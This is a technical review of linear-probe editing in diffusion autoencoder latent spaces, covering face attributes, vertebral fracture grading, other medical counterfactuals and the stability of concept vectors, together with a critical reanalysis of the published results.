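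The median rule takes much less computation, but it equalises only the probe's score. Two faces with the same logit can differ in how much they smile if the probe's score also depends on other features, such as the cheekbones. The rule also shrinks the smile in half of the real smiling faces, because their logits are above the median and the formula gives them a negative step.

### How well a linear classifier reads the code

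Preechakul and colleagues tested the probes on 30% of the CelebA-HQ faces and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen face without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Weighted across the 40 attributes, the average was 0.92 for z and 0.89 for codes in StyleGAN's W space. The two tied on baldness and gender, and z was ahead on everything else. The attributes themselves differed much more than the two spaces:

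| Attribute | z | W |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Smiling | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Wavy hair | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Oval face | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Pointy nose | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Big lips | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The comparison reflects more than the quality of the two spaces, because the W codes came from fitting photographs into the GAN, and that step may have lost some information.

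Unreliable labels may explain most of the low scores at the bottom of the table. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, a study of another editing method, trained several networks to predict the same attributes directly from photographs in the larger CelebA data set. One of them, ResNet-18, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faces with and without the attribute) of 98% for eyeglasses but only 63% for big lips and for oval faces. Balanced accuracy is not on the same scale as AUROC, but if a deep network trained on the photographs also does poorly on these attributes, the linear probe on z is unlikely to be the main problem. People probably disagree about which lips count as big, and a direction learned from such labels has no precise meaning.

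A high AUROC can also be misleading, because a probe can predict lipstick well even if its direction mostly changes gender. The lipstick probe has an AUROC of 0.98, but of the roughly 9,000 test faces, 3,273 are men and 5,064 have the lipstick label. If all the lipstick wearers are women, about 660 women wear none. A score that depended only on gender would then rank every lipstick wearer above every man and tie them with the remaining women, for an AUROC of about 0.92.

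### Image quality and identity after the edit

Preechakul and colleagues tested the edits by adding an attribute to faces that lacked it and comparing the results with two sets of real faces, one with the attribute and one without. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of features that an image-recognition network computes from each set of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

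| Comparison | Male | Smiling | Wavy hair | Young | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces with and without the attribute | 95.82 | 11.15 | 25.04 | 36.75 | 39.65 |
| Edited and real with it, diffusion autoencoder | 52.85 | 9.19 | 20.80 | 20.68 | 33.51 |
| Edited and real with it, StyleGAN W | 42.90 | 18.52 | 27.10 | 31.15 | 33.89 |
| Edited and real without it, diffusion autoencoder | 23.15 | 7.25 | 4.89 | 11.81 | 6.79 |
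| Edited and real without it, StyleGAN W | 66.92 | 22.15 | 20.70 | 31.15 | 27.54 |

The diffusion autoencoder's edited faces are closer to real faces with the attribute in four of the five cases, and closer to the faces they started from in all five. (The two StyleGAN figures for "young" are identical, which may be a copying error.)

Adding a smile with StyleGAN raised the FID between the unsmiling faces and the smiling ones from 11.15 to 18.52, so the edited faces seem less like smiling faces than the originals were. Fitting the photographs into the GAN probably changed them more than the smile did. Scores for StyleGAN's unedited reconstructions would show how much of its disadvantage comes from the fitting and how much from the editing direction.

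An edit can also get a better FID because it is entangled. In celebrity photographs, blond hair correlates with being a woman and wearing make-up. An edit that changed only hair colour should therefore leave a gap between the edited faces and the real blond ones. An edit that also changed gender and added make-up would close more of that gap and score better. The diffusion autoencoder's modest improvement for blond hair, from 39.65 to 33.51, could mean either that the edit was too weak or that it was suitably specific.

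For identity, Preechakul and colleagues used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to compare each face before and after editing. A score of 1 means that the network's representation has not changed:

| Edit | Diffusion autoencoder | StyleGAN W |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Young | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Smiling | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Male | 0.62 | 0.42 |

They attribute StyleGAN's lower scores partly to poor fitting. If editing rarely makes a face more like the original, the wavy hair row suggests that fitting alone lowers StyleGAN's scores by at most about 0.15, so most of the drop to 0.42 for "male" must come from the edit. An edit that did nothing would score close to 1, so these figures mean little without a measure of how far the attribute changed. The 0.98 for wavy hair is also easy to achieve, since face-recognition networks learn to ignore hairstyles.

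Preechakul and colleagues trained a network to distinguish edited faces from real photographs, and it was right between 92% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the number of decoding steps. The edited images evidently contain traces that people do not notice. A classifier could react to these traces instead of the edited concept.

### When the detail code holds too much

A diffusion autoencoder can reconstruct a photograph well even when z describes it poorly. When Preechakul and colleagues gave a face autoencoder a picture of a horse, it returned a picture reasonably close to the original. The detail code had stored what z could not describe, so parts of the horse were visible in that code, which should have looked like plain noise. The same happened to a lesser extent when they shifted a face sideways in the frame. They warn that codes for such images may no longer be interpretable. The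 unedited reconstruction of an unusual photograph may therefore look fine even though changing z has little predictable effect.

Even for ordinary faces, editing z cannot change anything stored only in the detail code. Kim and colleagues remove this limitation in their diffusion bridge autoencoder, where a second network computes the detail code, a noise pattern, from z. All the information the decoder receives about the image then passes through z, and editing z also changes the noise pattern. Computing the noise pattern this way is also faster, because the second network needs only one evaluation, while running the decoder backwards can take hundreds.

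Linear probes do better on this z than on the original diffusion autoencoder's. On CelebA, their average precision across 40 attributes (another measure of how well scores rank positive examples first) rose from 0.603 to 0.655. The gains were largest for attributes involving facial detail, such as shadows and hair, which fits the idea that this information had previously ended up in the detail code.

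The bridge design reproduces photographs less faithfully. The better of Kim and colleagues' two versions reaches an SSIM of 0.953, compared with 0.991 for the original design with its own detail code, and its squared error is about 40 times as large. They support their edits with example images only. The separate detail code is still better for retouching a photograph, but the bridge design makes more sense for seeing everything that z associates with a concept.

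### Separating concepts with extra labels

A better encoder does not remove entanglement, because the probe still learns from faces in which attributes occur together. Kirchner and colleagues encountered severe entanglement between action units 1 and 2, which raise the inner and outer parts of the eyebrows, because people usually move both parts together.

The predictor for one action unit also takes the labels of correlated action units as inputs. These labels can account for the part of the movement that merely accompanies the others, so the weights on z don't have to. The inputs exclude labels for anything the movement helps to cause, such as looking surprised. If inner-brow and outer-brow movements both make a face look surprised, then among surprised faces a weak inner-brow movement tends to go with a strong outer-brow movement. Including the label would therefore create an association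 between the two movements that does not otherwise exist.

For attributes that their data doesn't label, such as glasses, they used InterFaceGAN's method of projecting out the unwanted direction. Projection weakens the edit when two attributes really overlap, so they chose which attributes to project out by trial and error.

To check the result, they ran a commercial expression detector on the generated faces. The average absolute correlation between pairs of action units fell from 0.16 in real images to 0.09. Perfect edits would also give about 0.09, because each generated face shows exactly one of 12 movements. The presence of one movement rules out the others, which gives every pair a correlation of −1/11. The measured average is therefore what clean edits would produce, although it could conceal some pairs that still move together.

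### Keeping only the largest weights

Extra labels are often unavailable. *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs none. The method keeps only the few largest of the probe's weights and sets the rest to zero.

Lu and colleagues' autoencoder takes a separate code of 512 numbers from each of several encoder layers and passes it to the matching decoder layer. Early layers represent colour and texture, and later ones represent pose and gender. In the version for images of 256 by 256 pixels, the codes have 3,072 entries in total. Lu and colleagues train a probe on all of them, keep only the 24 weights with the largest absolute values, and move the codes in the direction those weights define.

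They observed that most weights are small and a few are large, and hypothesized that the large ones represent the attribute while the small ones are noise that causes entanglement. In their examples, editing with all the weights adds glasses when it makes a face older and make-up when it makes a face more feminine. With 24 weights, these side effects largely disappear.

Fifteen people compared four kinds of edit and chose the best:

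| Edit | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder, 24 weights | 76.2% |
| Hierarchical autoencoder, all weights | 22.8% |
| Original diffusion autoencoder, all weights | 1.0% |
| Original diffusion autoencoder, truncated weights | 0.0% |

Lu and colleagues count 2,100 votes, but 15 people answering 35 questions make only 525 choices. The larger number seems to include each of the four options separately. The preference is clear in either case. However, truncation won nothing when applied to the original autoencoder, so its success may depend on the layered code. (Since people chose only the best of four, the votes do not show whether truncation made the original autoencoder's edits better or worse.)

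A second test measured how much an edit changed parts of the image that it should not affect. For eyeglasses, this meant everything except the area around the eyes. Truncation reduced these changes for all eight attributes tested. For bags under the eyes, the LPIPS score fell from 0.194 to 0.130. Some of this reduction may come from truncation making edits weaker, since the test does not measure how much the attribute itself changed.

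Setting all but the K largest entries of the weight vector w to zero gives a vector w_K, which produces a weaker edit. Moving a code by s·w_K raises the logit by s(w·w_K), which equals s|w_K|² because the removed entries contribute nothing to the product, while moving it by s·w raises the logit by s|w|². If the 3,072 weights followed a normal distribution, the largest 24 would make up about 7% of |w|², so at the same s the truncated edit would have about 7% of the effect on the probe's score. Scaling w_K to the length of w would bring this to about 26%. Real weights may be more concentrated, but some loss is unavoidable, and a weaker edit also disturbs the rest of the picture less.

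The same problem affects the comparison of different values of K. In one example, glasses appear on a face as Lu and colleagues add more weights to the beard direction. Adding weights also strengthens the edit, so the glasses could come from the extra weights themselves or from the stronger edit.

### Are the small weights noise?

The distribution of the weights is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because random numbers have a similar distribution. Lu and colleagues rescale the absolute weights so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Among 3,072 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the largest absolute value is typically about 3.6 and the median is 0.67. After rescaling, half would be below about 0.19 and only about 7% above 0.5, even though no entry was special.

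Small weights can also keep an edit from changing other attributes. In a code with two entries, a probe for smiling might have weights (3, 1) and a probe for glasses might have weights (1, −3). Moving along (3, 1) changes the glasses logit by 3·1 + 1·(−3) = 0 per unit of s. If we drop the smaller weight and move along (3, 0), the glasses logit rises by 3 per unit, so truncation has introduced an entanglement. If the glasses weights were (0, 1) instead, the full direction would raise the glasses logit by 1 per unit, and dropping the smaller weight would remove that side effect. The size of a weight in the smiling probe doesn't determine whether dropping it adds or removes a side effect. Projection avoids this problem by using the glasses probe, but training that probe requires labels for glasses.

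Which of the probe's weights are large also depends on the choice of axes. The original diffusion autoencoder's decoder first passes z through a layer that computes weighted sums of its entries. If we rotated all the codes and adjusted this layer to match, every image would stay the same. The probe, rotated in the same way, would give the same predictions, but its largest weights would be on different entries. So the network's design does not tie individual entries of z to concepts.

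This objection applies less to the hierarchical autoencoder because its layers are separate. The weights for brown hair are concentrated in the first two layers and those for smiling in the fourth. Keeping the largest weights therefore also selects the relevant layers, which could explain why truncation worked for this model. Keeping all the weights from the relevant layers and none from the others would test this explanation.

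### CASL: training the axes to be sparse

CASL, a method by He and colleagues, deals with the problem of arbitrary axes by learning new ones. It uses an ordinary diffusion model, which has no encoder for z, and works on the activations at the narrowest layer of the model's network. This layer has 512 activations at each of 64 positions in the image.

The first stage trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each set of 512 numbers into a much longer list of features (65,536 in He et al.), most of them close to zero. The training loss is the error in rebuilding the original numbers plus a penalty on the sum of the features' absolute values. Rotating the features would change this sum, so the axes are no longer arbitrary. The penalty is smaller when a single feature carries a piece of information than when the same information is spread over many.

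In the second stage, He and colleagues identify which features matter for each concept by training a matrix M that turns the list of features f into a change in the activations, M·f plus a constant. The training signal comes from CLIP, a network that measures how well images match captions, rather than from labelled faces. One term in the loss rewards changes that move the picture towards the concept, for example from "face" towards "smiling face", and another penalises differences from the original picture.

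To edit an image, He and colleagues keep only the features with the largest weights in M, often just one, and set the others to zero. They multiply the remaining features by a strength α, apply M and add the result to the activations during the earlier, noisier half of decoding. With a single feature, the direction is always the same column of M, but the size of the change depends on how active the feature already is in the image. They present this as a way to test what the features mean, not as an editing tool.

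The score for the edits, called the editing precision ratio, is the average change in the target attribute's logit divided by the average change in the logits of all the other attributes, as measured by a separate classifier. On 32 CelebA-HQ faces per concept, one-feature edits had the highest ratio of the six methods for all five concepts. For smiling, the ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the next best method. For a big nose it was only 1.06, so the other attributes changed on average almost as much as the nose.

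The ratio has several weaknesses. It ignores the sign of each change, so an edit that removed a smile could score as well as one that added it. Averaging over all the other attributes can hide a large change in one of them. The ratio also depends on the classifier used for scoring. With ResNet-18, CASL ranked first for every concept, but when He and colleagues scored the same edits with a vision transformer, it ranked first only for "big nose". With VGG16, faces reconstructed without edits scored 0.907 for "big nose", slightly higher than the 0.902 for CASL's edits. He and colleagues recommend using the ratio only to compare methods under the same classifier.

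Using a single feature did not guarantee that the person stayed recognisable either. The average ArcFace similarity to the original fell from 0.94 for unedited reconstructions to 0.57 after adding a smile.

CASL offers a more direct test of whether low-ranked weights are noise. He and colleagues took the features with the largest weights in M and trained a linear support vector machine to detect the concept from those features alone, using 1,000 examples with it and 1,000 without. If the features below the first were noise, adding them would not help. It helped a great deal:

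| Concept | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |

Yet editing more features made the edits less precise. For smiling, the ratio stayed roughly constant as He and colleagues strengthened a one-feature edit. It fell as they strengthened edits to several features, and it fell steadily as they added features at a fixed strength. Noise cannot explain both results, but both would make sense if the lower-ranked features mix information about smiling with information about other attributes, which would help a classifier but make edits less precise.

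## Grading spinal fractures by distance from the boundary

Doctors grade many diseases by severity, so they may want to see how the same patient would look one or two grades worse. Atad and colleagues generated such images for vertebral compression fractures, in which a weakened vertebra collapses and loses height. Radiologists grade these fractures on the Genant scale, where G0 means no fracture, G1 a height loss of up to 25%, G2 a loss of 25% to 40%, and G3 a loss of more than 40%. The method predicts a vertebra's grade from the distance between its latent code and a probe's decision boundary. Reversing this calculation gives the code for any other grade.

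### Four grades from two groups

Atad and colleagues trained a diffusion autoencoder, without labels, on 12,019 slices from CT scans of the spine. Each slice measures 96 by 96 pixels and is centred on one vertebra, with its neighbours partly visible. The central vertebra is fractured in 1,248 slices, but only 220 of these are graded (74 G1, 102 G2 and 44 G3). A GAN with a separate encoder did worse on the same images. Its reconstructions mostly lost the cavity that marks the fracture, and a support vector machine trained on its codes detected fractures with an AUROC of only 0.74.

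The probe learns to distinguish G0 from G2 and G3 together. G1 plays no part in its training because radiologists often disagree about mild fractures. The signed distance of a code z from the probe's boundary is

D = (w·z + b)/|w|

To turn distances into grades, Atad and colleagues calculate the mean distance of the healthy vertebrae, D₀, and that of the G3 vertebrae, D₃. They then use the straight line that gives these two distances the grades 0 and 3:

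grade = 3(D − D₀)/(D₃ − D₀)

Rounding the result gives a Genant grade. Two points determine a line, so this calibration needs no examples of G1 or G2. However, someone still has to grade enough fractures to separate the severe ones from the mild ones.

The idea comes from Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021), who applied it in *LARGE* to faces in StyleGAN's latent space. They trained a probe using only left or right labels for the direction each head was turned, and found that distance from the probe's boundary explained 92% of the variation in the angle. For age, they calibrated a direction to an average error of 7.5 years using 20 labelled photographs, while a specialised method needed about 20,000 to do as well.

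### Reflecting a code or choosing a grade

For a plain "fractured or healthy" counterfactual, Atad and colleagues reflect the code across the boundary. With the unit vector that their printed formula leaves out, the rule is

z' = z − 2D·(w/|w|)

The omission is easy to miss in a program because numerical software will usually subtract a single number from every entry of a vector without reporting an error. The program would then move the latent code along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction unrelated to fractures. The vertebrae in the published images do collapse and recover, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

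To reach a chosen grade, they invert the calibration. If the line currently predicts grade g for a vertebra and we want grade g*, the code has to move by

(g* − g)(D₃ − D₀)/3

along w/|w|. Suppose healthy vertebrae lie at an average distance of −3 and G3 vertebrae at 3, so that each grade corresponds to 2 units. A vertebra at −2 has a predicted grade of 0.5 and needs a move of 5 units to reach G3. Reflecting it would move it 4 units, to a grade of 2.5.

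In this example, reflection turns grade g into 3 − g, so the healthiest-looking vertebra gets the worst fracture and a borderline one hardly changes. This makes it a poor way to show how a disease progresses. Inverting the calibration treats every vertebra alike, but it starts from the predicted grade, so if the line gives a healthy vertebra a grade of 1, the edit meant to take it to G3 will move it only two grades.

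### Detection and grading

In the table, detection means distinguishing G0 from G2 and G3. The grading column gives the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for G0, G2 and G3. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its predicted cases that are correct with the share of its real cases that the method finds.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Grading (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, line through the G0 and G3 means | 0.96 | 0.44 |
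| Support vector machine, line through the G0 and G3 means | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Support vector machine, line fitted to G0, G2 and G3 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Support vector machine, cubic curve fitted to G0, G2 and G3 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine trained on the grades | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet121, a deep network trained on the labelled images | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The overall scores make the fracture grading look better than it is. The labelled set contains 4,124 healthy vertebrae and 146 with G2 or G3. If the test set has a similar mix, a program that labelled every vertebra healthy would score about 0.33. With F1 close to 1 for the healthy class, an overall score of 0.51 means the two fracture grades average just under 0.3. Even the deep network scores only about 0.5 on them.

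The scores also don't measure how well the method identifies G1, because the evaluation counts every prediction below G2 as healthy. G2 is therefore the only intermediate grade whose position on the line has been tested against real labels.

The linear layer is better at detecting fractures but worse at grading them. This is possible because AUROC measures only whether fractured vertebrae score higher than healthy ones, not how G2 and G3 fractures score relative to each other. Training doesn't reward the right order either, since it treats G2 and G3 as one class. Someone choosing a probe for editing by its detection accuracy could therefore pick the direction that represents severity less well. The labelled set has only 44 severe fractures, though, so a few vertebrae could account for the difference between 0.44 and 0.51.

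### Is severity linear?

The cubic curve scored 0.56 and the line 0.42, which Atad and colleagues take as a sign that severity is not a linear function of distance. But the line scored 0.51 when they calibrated it without any G2 examples. Adding information should not make a calibration worse, so the line's lower score with G2 examples suggests a problem with the fit.

The imbalance between the classes probably explains why a cubic fits better than a line. The fit presumably used individual vertebrae, because three class means cannot determine a cubic's four coefficients. Healthy vertebrae outnumber the others by 28 to 1, so an ordinary least-squares line has to stay near zero over the whole range of healthy codes, which leaves it too low where the fractures are. A cubic can stay flat over that range and then rise steeply, so it would fit better even if the average distance increased equally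 from each grade to the next.

The uneven steps of the Genant scale are not enough to explain the result either. If distance tracked height loss exactly and severe fractures averaged a 50% loss, the line through the two means would assign grades between 1.5 and 2.4 to losses of 25% to 40%, and nearly all of these would round correctly to G2. Nitzan and colleagues found that curves were no better than a line for head pose and age, even with a thousand labelled faces, but they warned that linearity is unlikely to hold for every attribute.

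Whether severity is linear in distance is also a separate question from whether a straight path is right. Replacing the line with a cubic changes how far along w the images for G1 and G2 lie, but every image still comes from the same straight path. The support vector machine trained on the grades, which isn't restricted to a single direction, reached 0.59, only slightly above the cubic's 0.56. One direction therefore seems to capture most of what a linear classifier can learn about the grades from these codes.

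None of these scores measures the edited images. Measuring them would be unusually easy for fractures, because the Genant scale grades fractures by height loss. One could check that the vertebra in an image generated for G2 has lost 25% to 40% of its height. Atad and colleagues instead show five examples, three of which they consider well calibrated.

### The lung

When Atad and colleagues moved the latent codes of two vertebra images, one healthy and one severely fractured, far in the healthy direction, a lung appeared in both images. Fractures are most common in the lower back, whereas lungs are visible next to the vertebrae of the chest. The edits had apparently moved the vertebrae up the spine, to where fractures are rare. An earlier version of the work, *Semantic Latent Space Regression of Diffusion Autoencoders for Vertebral Fracture Grading* (Keicher, Atad and colleagues, 2023), described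 the corresponding figure without mentioning a lung.

The image is wrong as a picture of the same vertebra without a fracture, but it could still be a correct explanation of the probe. If the probe has learned that vertebrae near a lung are usually healthy, an edit that raises its confidence in "healthy" should add a lung. Atad and colleagues favour this reading and present the lung as an example of how counterfactuals can reveal a model's biases. The codes do contain the information the probe would need to learn this, since they cluster by the vertebra's position in the spine.

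However, a lung can also appear when the probe's score does not depend on position. Let c be how compressed a vertebra is and p how far down the spine it lies, and suppose the code has two entries, c − p and p. A probe with weights (1, 1) then computes (c − p) + p = c. Lowering both entries by 1, towards "healthy", lowers c by 2 and p by 1. The decoded vertebra is less compressed but also higher up the spine, because the edit changes the second entry, which the probe uses only to cancel the p in the first.

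The decoder may also be responsible for the lung, which appeared only on long moves. Codes moved that far may no longer resemble those of real scans, and the decoder's output may then reflect its own biases more than the probe's.

Real scans could help decide between these explanations. If the probe relies on position, healthy vertebrae in the chest should have lower fracture scores than equally healthy ones in the lower back, whereas if it only cancels position out, the scores should be about the same. Atad and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they suggest separate models for different parts of the spine because the grades were easier to tell apart among the similar-looking vertebrae L1 to L4. Training the probe on those vertebrae alone would probably remove the lung too, whatever its cause.

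### The wrong vertebra

In one of the two badly calibrated examples, the central vertebra stays the same from grade to grade while the one above it collapses. The labels refer only to the central vertebra, but the autoencoder was trained without labels, and its codes must also describe the neighbouring vertebrae to reconstruct the whole slice. Atad and colleagues conclude that the codes do not separate a fracture in the central vertebra from one in an adjacent vertebra.

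The image can't show a patient how this vertebra might deteriorate, but it does suggest a specific error to look for. A probe that responds to any fracture in view should give false alarms for healthy vertebrae with a fractured neighbour. Every slice is centred on a different vertebra, so the data probably include many such cases. If the false alarms occur, the edit has revealed a weakness in the classifier, and masking the neighbours before encoding, as Keicher and colleagues suggest, should improve both the grading and the images.

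### Discs, retinas and brains

Atad and colleagues applied the same method to other kinds of scan and asked a clinician to examine some of the results. One intervertebral disc was edited to grade V, the most severe on the Pfirrmann scale, but it lost only a little brightness and height, and the clinician would have called it grade II. Retinal images edited from diabetic disease to healthy came out blurred. In one brain scan, the edit removed only part of the edema (swelling) around a tumour. Some edits also changed the size of the brain.

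The failure to produce a convincing grade V disc is unsurprising, because the calibration being inverted was weak. Its predicted grades were wrong by 0.87 to 0.89 on average, depending on the probe, while always answering "grade III" would give an error of about 0.99 on the labelled discs. Atad and colleagues correctly describe their results on these tasks as comparable to a fully supervised network's, but the network was hardly better on discs, with an error of 0.83.

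The change in brain size has the same kind of explanation as the change in the lung. The data set contains one randomly chosen slice per brain, labelled by whether edema is visible in it. Slices near the top of the head show a smaller cross-section and are presumably less likely to contain edema, so size can help predict the label. The clinicians suspected a bias of this kind. But saying that the edit shows what the probe learned is less informative here, because the probes learned little, with an AUROC of 0.57 for the support vector machine and 0.63 for the linear layer.

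The probes did much better on retinas (0.82 and 0.83), so the blur must have another explanation. Early diabetic damage often consists of tiny spots, and blurring is one way to remove them. The blur might also come from the decoder, which was trained on only 1,200 retinal images.

### Later work on diseases with stages

In *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders*, Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2025) extended the method from slices to whole brain scans. They trained a probe to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people (AUROC 0.89) and added multiples of its weights to the codes. Moving a patient's code towards "healthy" enlarged the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's, and narrowed the fluid-filled ventricles. The changes grew steadily as the step size rose from 0 to 5.

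These edits are not calibrated, so a step of 1.5 does not correspond to any stage of the disease. The data set also included 4,603 scans of people with mild cognitive impairment, an intermediate stage, which could have been used to check whether the codes lie in the right order. Lozupone and colleagues judged the edits by eye and call for tests of whether the direction mixes disease with ageing. Age would do little to help the probe separate the two groups, since they differ by only about a year on average. But ageing also shrinks the brain, so an edit could make someone look older even if the probe learned nothing about age.

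They did test straight paths against real intermediate scans in a different experiment. For 30 people with at least three scans, they blended the codes of an early and a late scan and compared the decoded result with a scan taken in between. The structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.97 when the nearest scan used was six months away, and stayed above 0.93 for gaps of up to two years. But brains change slowly, and it is hard to tell how much the blending contributed without the score for simply reusing the nearest scan. *AD-DAE* (2025), which also models Alzheimer's with a diffusion autoencoder, reports that straight moves in its latent space approximate non-linear changes in the volumes of brain regions. Unlike the fracture model, it is designed to separate progression from the features that identify a person.

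*Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation* (Wang, Ru and colleagues, 2025) deals with knee arthritis, which has five grades, and moves codes towards a neighbouring grade in many small steps instead of along a straight line. Each step combines a push that raises a trained classifier's score for that grade, a pull towards codes typical of real X-rays, and random noise that fades out along the way. This should help avoid unrealistic images like those at the far end of a long straight move. However, the classifier needs labelled examples of every grade, and avoiding that requirement is the main advantage of the fracture method.

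Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, allow a curved path for a different purpose, to explain a separate network that estimates age from photographs. They adjust a face's code until the network predicts a chosen age. For a face with a predicted age of 20, raising the prediction to 40 mainly added an earring and changed the smile and nose. Raising it to 60 also altered the jaw and thinned the hair, and raising it to 80 made the lips and eyebrows thinner. A straight edit would add the same vector to the code at every step, although the decoder could still turn equal steps into different visible changes.

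Their method also often added glasses to make young faces look old, which raised the same question as the lung. To answer it, Ha and Bender used an unrelated image editor to add glasses to real photographs, changing only the area around the eyes. The network's age estimates rose by seven years on average, and by eleven in one case. The editor did not use the autoencoder's codes, so entanglement in the latent space cannot explain the increase. The network must have been responding to the glasses or to something else the editor changed around the eyes.

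## Chest X-rays and the stability of the direction

A probe trained on a different sample of images has different weights, so its edits differ too. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025) measures how much the direction changes for chest X-rays. It uses the autoencoder from *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), which has no separate code for detail, so the decoder has to rebuild the whole X-ray from a latent code of 4,608 numbers.

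Maksudov and colleagues trained each probe on 500 X-rays, half labeled with a finding, such as an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), and half without that label. They moved each X-ray's code in both directions along the probe's weights and mapped where the edited images differed from the originals.

### Agreement between samples

They trained probes for atelectasis on repeated samples from two collections, NIH and CheXpert, and also averaged the weight vectors from each collection. The table gives the cosine similarity between the resulting directions.

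| Vectors compared | Both NIH | Both CheXpert | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single probes | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| A single probe and an average | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Two averages | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

Random vectors had similarities near 0 with a spread of about 0.03, so even a similarity of 0.10 is above chance. Maksudov and colleagues call 0.10 very high for a space with so many dimensions and conclude that the directions are stable. But agreement above chance is a low standard for an editing direction, and some of the figures are inflated.

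The average similarity of 0.27 seems to include comparisons of probes with themselves. Ten probes make 100 ordered pairs, and ten of these pair a probe with itself, which gives a similarity of 1. If different probes have an average similarity of c, the overall average is 0.1 + 0.9c. The unrounded average is 0.265, so c = 0.18. The reported standard deviation of 0.245 supports this, because ten values of 1 and ninety values near 0.18 have almost exactly that spread. The same calculation for CheXpert gives 0.13.

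If two probes' weight vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.18, an edit along the first that raises its logit by 5 raises the second's by only 18% as much, or 0.9. The edit may therefore cross the first probe's decision boundary but not the second's, even though both were trained to detect the same finding on the same collection.

The 0.97 is also misleading. If n unit vectors have an average similarity of c, their average has a squared length of 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c. The dot product of two averages made from separate probes is still c on average, so their cosine is about

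nc/(1 + (n − 1)c)

For n = 10 and c = 0.18 this is 0.69. To reach 0.97, each average would need about 160 separate probes, but the paper mentions four sets of vectors in one place and ten vectors in another. The averages must therefore have shared most of their probes or training images. The similarity of 0.51 between single probes and averages also suggests shared probes, since it is the value expected if each average contains the probes compared with it.

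Averaging does make the direction more stable, though less than 0.97 suggests. The last column below estimates how close the result is to the direction that an unlimited number of probes would give:

| Probes averaged | Similarity of two separate averages | Similarity to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

### Why equally accurate probes disagree

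Suppose codes have three entries and there are two training examples, (1, 0, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0, 0) without it. Probes with weights (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) both give these examples logits of 2 and −2, but the cosine between the two weight vectors is only 0.37.

The difference may not show up in new images either. If the third entry stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in real images, it changes the second probe's logit by at most 0.5, which is rarely enough to change a prediction. But an edit along (2, 0, 5) moves the third entry two and a half times as far as the first. So two probes can classify equally well but produce very different edits.

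The X-ray codes constrain the direction much less. Five hundred codes span at most 500 of the 4,608 dimensions, and adding a vector perpendicular to all of them to the classifier's weights changes no training logit. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in brain imaging, where a scan usually has many more measurement points than a study has scans. Many sets of weights then fit the data equally well, and the choice between them depends on the penalty used in training.

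The usual penalty on the length of w removes any part of w that is perpendicular to all the training codes, because that part adds length without improving the fit. In the example, it rules out (2, 0, 5). The penalty makes w unique for each sample, but w is then a weighted sum of the training codes, so it still depends on which images are in the sample.

### Stronger penalties and larger samples

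As the penalty grows, individual training examples matter less. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that when both groups have equally many examples, making this penalty very strong turns w into a shortened version of the mean difference, which is the average code with the concept minus the average code without it.

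The covariance of the mean difference across samples is Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the codes in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Doubling both groups halves the sampling variance. Averaging ten mean differences from separate samples of equal size gives the same vector as pooling all the images and computing a single mean difference.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found a similar rule for logistic regression and support vector machines. They trained 50 vectors at each of several sample sizes, on images, text and tables, and the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly chosen comparison examples. On the tabular data, the mean difference was the most stable method for a given amount of computing. Their measure also depends on the length of the vectors, so comparing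 methods is fair only if the vectors have similar lengths. *ConEx*, a 2026 method for explaining image classifiers, uses mean differences because they are robust.

Wenkmann and Garreau's main theorem assumes that the concept examples are fixed and only the number of comparison examples grows. With 50 images of stripes, for example, the direction stabilizes as comparison images are added, but it still depends on those 50 images. *α-TCAV* (2026) reports the same 1/N rate when both groups are random samples.

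Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many examples as possible in a single run when steering a model with a direction. Maksudov and colleagues had 11,559 NIH X-rays with atelectasis, so they could have trained one probe on far more than 250 of them, but they do not compare such a probe with their averages.

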